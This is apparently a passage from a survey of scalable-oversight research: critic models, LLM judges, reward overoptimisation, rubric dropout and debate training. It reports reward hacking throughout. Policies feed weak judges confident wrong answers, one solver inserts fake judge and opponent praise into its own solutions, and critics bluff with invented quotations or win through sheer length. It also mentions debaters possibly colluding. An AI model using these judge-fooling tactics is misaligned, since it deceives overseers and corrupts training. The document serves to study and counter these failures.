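The critic also helped with answers that people had already approved. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Comparing the two figures doesn't isolate how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.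 But flagging suspicious answers is itself useful when people can recheck only a few.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones far more often than people did. To control this, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training a policy, since finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

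Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's critique and delete or add comments. The resulting critiques were much more thorough than those people wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than the model's own. They weren't more thorough than the model's, so the people contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they didn't train one to test this. They warned that it might not, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of its own. If the critic always objects to a harmless way of writing code and people accept the objection, the policy will learn to avoid that style. They described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and didn't know whether a second step would work.

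### When help makes people worse

A person with a helper can still do worse than a person alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time.

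The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, and individual raters' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower accuracy where the verdict was wrong.

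Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well brought their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. An average over ordinary cases would therefore overstate how well people with AI help judge a policy that has learned to exploit the AI's mistakes.

With the evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were much better than before, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Help that included the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered raters' accuracy on the hard sentences. Jain and colleagues concluded that developers would have to keep adapting the help as raters improve.

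Leike and colleagues also gave the example of a helper that reviews research written by an AI system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested this kind of help on papers from the *Nature* family of journals, with 45 scientists assessing the reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) gives the main result for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. The model scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct, so people using them would still have to weed out false alarms. Three AI reviewers of the same paper also tended to raise the same points, so a second or third often added little. Extra helpers, like extra voters in ALBA, are worth much less when they overlook the same things.

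One way to reward a critic is to let a model revise its answer after reading the critique, then reward the critic if the new answer is correct. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this didn't produce effective critics by itself, because learning to tell good answers from bad ones conflicted with learning to give useful feedback. Its method therefore starts with a stage that directly rewards the critic for judging answers correctly. This might help with the gap that Saunders and colleagues found, but it needs training questions with answers that a program can check.

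*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) took up the second step that McAleese and colleagues had left open. It proposes that a person who can't judge an answer, or even a critique of it, may still be able to judge a critique of that critique. The paper reports promising results with models of varying capability. This approach still depends on the last critique being easier to judge than the first.

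### Rewards within a tree of subtasks

By 2026, models were also learning to split up tasks for themselves. A recursive agent can give part of its task to a new copy of itself, which can do the same, producing a tree of subtasks. If only the final result earns a reward, a copy that did good work in a failed tree gets no credit. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) introduced RAO, which rewards each copy for succeeding at its own subtask and adds a bonus based on how many of the copies it directly created succeed.

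Someone still has to decide whether a subtask succeeded. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent does much of this itself, using a method called SERA. Before a parent hands over a subtask, it writes a rubric, a list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The rubric can't change after the child starts. When the child finishes, another copy of the same model scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The child's reward is

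g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

where each w is a weight, each c is a score, and g is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 otherwise. Suppose a child has to make some sticks in a crafting game. Having the sticks carries a weight of 0.7, and leaving enough wood for the next job carries a weight of 0.3. A child that makes the sticks but leaves only half the wood earns 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The root agent's reward is the real outcome of the whole task.

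An agent that both writes the criteria and profits from the scores could drift towards easy criteria. SERA therefore trains rubric-writing separately. Several copies attempt the same subtask, and an outside check, by either a program or another language model, determines which ones succeeded. For each success i and failure j, the rubric incurs a penalty of

max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

where s is the rubric's score and δ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives the success 0.7 and the failure 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.1. An easy rubric that gives both full marks incurs 0.2, so inflating the scores doesn't pay.

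A third reward is for splitting the task well. If the whole task succeeds, each decision to delegate gets a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's end points beneath it, so a delegation that leads to six of ten end points gets 0.6. Every delegation in a failed tree gets zero.

Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two sets of text-based tasks. TextCraft-Synth involves crafting items from recipes, and TextWorld-Sync involves coordinating several agents. The table gives the share of whole tasks that each version completed:

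| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores, without training to write rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubric scores, with training to write rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus the reward for delegating | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Most of the improvement on TextWorld-Sync came after the model learned to write better rubrics. SERA needed about 36,000 calls to an outside judge there, compared with RAO's 148,000. On TextCraft-Synth, training on the model's own rubric scores gave 74.8%, compared with 73.1% when the much larger model Kimi wrote and applied the rubrics. That difference was little more than the variation between runs.

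The outside check was important. When the researchers added a reward for rubrics that spread scores widely, whether or not successes scored higher, performance on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A rubric can get this reward by separating attempts that all failed, or even by ranking failures above successes.

No person judges anything in SERA's training loop. Its rewards depend on tasks whose final result a program can verify. The SERA paper leaves tasks without such a check, including novels and book summaries, to future work.

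## A fixed language model as judge

Developers often use a language model to judge a policy's answers when no program can check them, as with medical advice, and people can't read everything the policy writes in training. In the simplest arrangement, the judge's parameters stay fixed while the policy changes.

People choose the judge and write its instructions. After that, their judgement affects the policy only through how the judge applies those instructions.

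### Constitutional AI

The approach began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels marking answers as harmful. The researchers instead wrote sixteen short principles. One is to choose whichever of two responses a wise and polite person would be more likely to give.

Training went as follows:

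1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful. It criticises its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times, and a second model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
2. This second model, the future assistant, writes two answers to each prompt.
3. A separate language model, the feedback model, reads both answers and one randomly chosen principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better.
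4. A preference model (another name for a reward model) learns from these choices, and the assistant trains against it by reinforcement learning.

The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People supplied another 135,296 for helpfulness, so the method replaced only half of the human labelling.

The preference model was trained to match the feedback model's probabilities, so if the feedback model put 70% on one answer, the target was 70%. These probabilities were fairly accurate when the feedback model answered straight away. When it reasoned first, it usually put nearly all the probability on one answer, so in that case Bai and colleagues limited the targets to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula from the 2017 backflip experiments, a 60% preference means that the rewards differ by 0.4, while a 99% preference means a difference of 4.6. Without the limit, the assistant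 learned to give more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers rated the finished assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and it almost never dodged a question. Some of that advantage probably comes from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the feedback model judged better than people given the same instructions would have.

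When training went on too long, the assistant responded too harshly to harmful requests or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. An advantage of written principles is that developers can change the goal by editing a sentence and having the model label the data again.

### Scores, comparisons and checklists

Constitutional AI used the model's verdicts to train a reward model. Many newer systems use the verdict directly as the reward.

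The verdict can be a score, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Each answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to

(r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its own score and the other two figures come from the whole group. Suppose four of eight answers deserve a 6 and four deserve a 7. The better ones get +1 and the weaker ones −1. If the judge mistakenly gives one of the weaker answers a 10, the mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to about 1.2. The overrated answer now gets about +2.4, and the four better answers get nothing.

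Such slips are common. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, sixteen times over. The median agreement between the sixteen rankings was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They guessed that stable training needs about 0.9. Scoring every answer several times helps but takes a lot of compute. Their remedy, which takes less, treats the scoring scale as a series of thresholds (at least 2, at least 3, and so on), normalises each one separately and adds up the results. For one model, the better version of this method averaged 0.481 over three benchmarks, compared with 0.469 for plain GRPO.

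As with ALBA's overseers, random slips like these do less harm than consistent mistakes, which the policy can learn to exploit.

The judge can also compare answers, as the feedback model did. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) first trained a judge on problems with known answers. The judge then reasoned about several of the policy's answers together, and its comparisons became the rewards. This worked better than reward models that output a number without reasoning, on mathematics, physics and instruction following. Judges trained on the policy's own answers also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was only prompted to judge.

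A language model can judge answers better than a rule-based checker even when the right answer is known, because the same matrix or equation can be written in many forms. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. o3 was right in 94% of them.

For open-ended tasks, the judge often works through a rubric. SERA's agents wrote their own, but here the developers fix one for each prompt before training. With K criteria, the reward is

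R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks at what age children are prone to a certain elbow injury. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to stating the right ages, 3 to explaining why older children are safer, and 2 to being brief. A short answer with the right ages and no explanation earns 7/10.

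*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward for matching a known answer is a special case of a rubric reward, with a single criterion. Rubrics can also supplement a check of the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument that such a check would miss. People can also read a rubric to see what the policy is being trained to do, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters. But the judge can still be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion.

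### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured overoptimisation before model judges were common. Tracking true quality through a long training run would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They defined its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one of the small models while tracking the gold reward.

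They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting point. For choosing the best of n answers, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how fast true quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the training method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it reaches 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. The small model's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

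Two effects may explain the gap between the score and true quality. First, some of the score is noise, so a high-scoring answer is partly a lucky one. Under simple assumptions, noise makes the true gain smaller than the score suggests but never turns it into a loss. Second, the policy may leave the range of answers that the reward model learned from, which would explain the fall in true quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit.

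Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable policy did not exploit the reward any faster. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues expected that much more capable systems might actively manipulate the reward and break the pattern.

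At any given distance from the model's starting point, the gold reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. This result might depend on the experiment's settings.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like those it learned from. These tests can miss the errors that matter most, because training the policy changes which answers it gives.

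In the earlier three-answer example, the overseer rated the worthless answer C as perfect. If the starting policy gave C once in 10,000 times instead of once in a hundred, the overseer's average error on that policy's answers would be only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of missing C. A policy that maximised the overseer's score would still always give C.

Keeping the policy near its starting point protects only weakly against flaws this rare. A policy that gives C half the time has a KL divergence from that point of about 3.9, well within the range that Gao and colleagues studied. Making the flaw a hundred times rarer divides the average error by a hundred, but raises the divergence only to about 6.2.

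*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true value of the policy it produces rather than by its prediction error on the original data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model during training as the policy changes. It uses the same comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to give. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but it can't correct a flaw that appears nowhere in the data, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

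More comparisons do reveal rarer flaws, but the return on them is poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Allowing much more than log M invites overoptimisation, and allowing less wastes some of the data. The problem resembles picking the largest of many random numbers from a bell curve. The largest of a thousand is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million only about 4.9.

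To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Smaller reward models learned from these labels and then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The square root of log M fitted the best true reward far better than M did, though for the smallest models log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Either way the growth is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. They used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of existing answers, and have yet to test the formula with human labels or on a policy that is being trained.

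### School mathematics under a frozen judge

A prompted judge has not learned from a particular set of comparisons, but it has errors from the start that a policy can find. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly and how far a policy exploits these errors. The tasks came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers, so Wang could check the judge's verdicts.

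The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, that had first learned to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. The judge read a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". Training used no KL penalty. Wang tried twelve pairings of a policy with a judge and trained each two to four times.

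The table shows results for the six pairings with Qwen2.5 judges on 200 problems kept out of training. Accuracy is measured on the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Policy | Judge | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
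| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing, even at its peak during training, and it collapsed under the weaker judges. Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent, confident solutions with an ordinary mistake in the setup or arithmetic.

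Unlike in the curves that Gao and colleagues found, true quality did not clearly rise before it fell. Accuracy did seem to rise during training, when the policy draws its answers at random. For the larger policy under the 3B judge, the accuracy of random draws rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely answer rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The policy was mainly giving the answers it already favoured more consistently. A developer who watched only the training answers could easily have mistaken this for an improvement at mathematics.

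To test whether these policies could improve at all in so short a training run, Wang repeated the recipe with a reward for the correct answer. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 in accuracy on 500 problems, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, which is indistinguishable from no gain, so we can conclude little from its flat accuracy under the better judges. Unlike the weaker judges, though, the correct reward didn't make it collapse.

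### Is it the judge, or the gap?

Judge hacking may happen because the policy is too capable for its judge. If so, hacking depends on the gap in ability between the two, and a developer could use a weak judge for a weak policy. The alternative is that some judges are easier to fool, whichever policy they evaluate.

To measure how deeply a judge was fooled, Wang divided the rise over training in the share of wrong answers it accepted by the largest rise possible. With its threshold set to accept 80% of right answers, the 3B judge at first accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers, and late in training it accepted about 86%. That is a rise of about 60 points out of a possible 73.5, so the judge was roughly 80% fooled. The 7B judge was only about 40% fooled by either policy.

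Judges that were better before training tended to be fooled less deeply. Wang measured a judge's quality as the chance that it scores a right answer higher than a wrong one. Across the twelve pairings, the correlation between quality and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less, but size did not reliably predict depth across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen model was 37% fooled by the smaller policy, the Llama model 67% and the OLMo model 85%.

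Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance are evidence against the size gap between judge and policy as an explanation of speed. The 3B judge was about six times the size of the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was about five times the size of the 1.5B policy. If the gap determined the speed, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge, but it reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner. That figure exaggerates the difference because the halfway mark is just above the level at which the 7B judge settled. At a lower mark, the factor was 2.6.

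Twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the two explanations formally, and Wang does not choose between them. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case debate training is meant for.

The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters for the policies and 8 billion for the judges, far below the leading models of 2026. The experiments used one kind of task and one judge prompt, and the judges answered in a single word without reasoning first. Letting a judge reason might help, but Wang cites work by Liu and colleagues in which policies trained with reasoning judges still did well partly by producing misleading answers.

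Adding a judge from another family might also help. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama model that was not used in training. Wrong answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama model to some extent, so the better judges' errors overlapped more with Llama's. Other researchers have also found that more accurate models share more errors.

### Rubric Dropout

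A rubric gives the policy a fixed set of targets. Many criteria, such as clear language or good organisation, recur across thousands of prompts. If the policy finds an easy way to satisfy one of them, every later step rewards it again.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed this in Qwen3 models trained on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini applied the rubrics during training. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions from other benchmarks, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use at every step.

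On the medical questions, the scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the policy was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the length limit. The training judge's mistakes were almost all in the policy's favour. It often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and the reverse happened in at most 3.1% of cases.

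The remedy is to leave out a new random part of the rubric at each step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This takes one extra line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

Dropout might work because it makes the reward noisier for an answer that depends on a single criterion, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. For example, two answers might each beat a rival by 4 points, one on a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 2 points. But the lead on one criterion is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, while the broader lead has a standard deviation of only 1. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

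These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria left out | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, but scores fell less afterwards. The improvement was largest on criteria about substance, such as clinical accuracy or a study's limitations. The reward on the full training rubrics stayed about the same. Leaving out about 60% of the criteria did worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than the ordinary rubric, perhaps because the policy is learning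 to exploit those criteria.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice in different words. If each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, and the requirement still earns reward the rest of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. For the 8B policy, grouping added another 0.8 points on the medical questions and 1.5 on the scientific ones.

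The gains are modest, and nearly every setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The stronger judge is also a language model and makes errors. Even with half the criteria left out, the score on the scientific questions fell by 16.4 points from its peak. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training at the peak, with or without dropout. For developers who can't, dropout reduces the harm from training too long.

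Leaving out half the criteria also works only on tricks tied to particular criteria. If a confident false statement convinces the judge on most of the rubric, it will still be rewarded.

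## Adding a critic: debate training

A second model might keep a judge from believing a false statement by reading the answer first and pointing out the mistake. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge who may know less than either of them, and the verdict sets both their rewards. The hope is that the judge can recognise flaws more easily once the other system has pointed them out, which would make giving a flawless answer the surest way to win.

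Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about a text, assigning them the wrong answer half the time. The judge became more accurate, but a model that is told which side to argue doesn't learn to choose better answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answers and measured whether they improved. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

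### An overseer that grows with the policy

The experiment, run at Google DeepMind, uses one policy as both the solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and the critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. The policy is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose parameters never change.

The judge and the critic form an amplified overseer like Amplify(X) in the 2018 paper. The frozen judge takes the person's place, and the critic is the only copy of the model X. As X gets better at mathematics, the critic can find subtler mistakes, so the overseer improves even though nobody retrains the judge. Unlike the person in the 2018 scheme, the judge can't ask its own questions, and the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is correct.

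Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, compared the two methods in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of choosing a travel destination. Amplification would split the choice into subtasks, while in debate two models would each propose a destination and criticise the other's.

ALBA used an earlier agent as overseer so that no agent helped set its own reward. Debate gives up that protection and relies instead on competition, since the critic gains whatever the solver loses. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that this works only if both sides try their hardest to win. Models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so debate training has to start before a model would collude.

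People influence the reward only indirectly, by choosing the judge, writing the rules and auditing the results. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver ends up giving better answers.

### The reward for one debate

A debate has three steps:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
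2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.

If r is the share of the eight votes that go to the solver, the rewards are

solver: r

critic: 1 − r − λ × (words over the limit)

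where λ sets the size of the penalty. With six votes for the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and a critic that kept to the limit gets 0.25. A player whose private reasoning isn't in the required format gets −1 instead.

One debate from late in training was about three positive numbers with a product of 1, which the original problem states as ratios. Their sum, E, and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. That product is E × (8 − E) = 16 − (E − 4)², so it is smallest when E is as far from 4 as possible.

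The solver showed that E cannot be below about 3.62, assumed it could equal this limit, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic replied that no three positive numbers give that value of E. In the vote that Kenton and colleagues reproduce, the judge worked through the algebra, agreed with the critic and rejected the answer. The lowest possible value of E is about 3.81, and the smallest product is about 15.97. If seven of the eight votes went against the solver, the solver would get 0.125 and the critic 0.875.

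To train both roles, the system picks one of the turns at random. It generates the earlier turns once and keeps them fixed, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues each one to a verdict. The policy learns either from several solutions to the same problem or from several critiques of the same solution.

A critic helps if it lowers the judge's acceptance rate more for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the judge alone accepts a sound solution 80% of the time and a slick but wrong one 90% of the time. The policy will then learn to produce slick, wrong solutions. If critiques lower those rates to 70% and 30%, the sound solution gets more reward, but if they lower both rates by 20 points, the slick one still does.

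### Accuracy and the judge's verdicts

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The researchers withheld the known answers from debate training and used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

At its peak, the policy solved 72.6% of the validation problems when it trained against the judge alone and 74.7% when it trained with debate. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

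(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The improvement is only about two percentage points, and it comes from four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

After the peak, accuracy with the judge alone fell while the reward kept rising, the same overoptimisation that Wang found with frozen judges. With debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. A developer with no answer key can't see when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

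To follow the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts track the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones scores 0.61. If it later accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its score falls to 0.20, although it is still correct 72% of the time. In the experiment, the score declined steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

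Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solution that seemed to come from the judge or from an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 had already been typed. The solver assumed that letter 9 had yet to arrive and would be typed first, which gave 128 orders. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. The solver then added remarks in which an imaginary opponent found no flaws and an imaginary judge praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

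Debate training mostly avoided these tricks, though the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Training was also slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

When a further experiment used a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the skill of pleasing the judge carried over better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

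### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To test whether debate could help an even weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer solve most problems itself. They then compared the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and a longer debate in which the solver could reply to the critique.

The judge's verdicts were most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable without a critic, and the solver's accuracy ranked the same way. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a critic. In early tests with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

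The arguments were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed in front of the weak judge. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. When allowed to reply, the solver used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

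In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that rebuttals neither helped nor hurt on code and logic tasks. However, they did not train the debaters to debate, so the critics had no chance to learn the bluffs that a rebuttal might expose.

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. The researchers call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

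### When the critic fools the judge

The word limits were essential. In early runs without them, critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every debate. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players.

The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because conceding brought it almost no reward. A critic prompted to attack ended up behaving the same way. Even within the word limits, critics mixed real objections with bold type, claims of catastrophic error and quibbles about the problem's wording. In one case, the critic objected to how a correct solution to a logarithm problem handled a zero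 term, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

A 150-word limit also rules out some honest critiques. A subtle error may take a page to explain, and a critic that can't fit the explanation into 150 words may do better with a simple but false objection.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less control over the critic. They compared a short debate, in which the critic replied once, with a longer one, in which the solver then answered and the critic replied again.

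| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Similar to AIME | Harder levels of the MATH dataset |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Who speaks last | Critic, or solver in the rebuttal runs | Critic |
| Repetition | Four main debate runs | One run of each kind |
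| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
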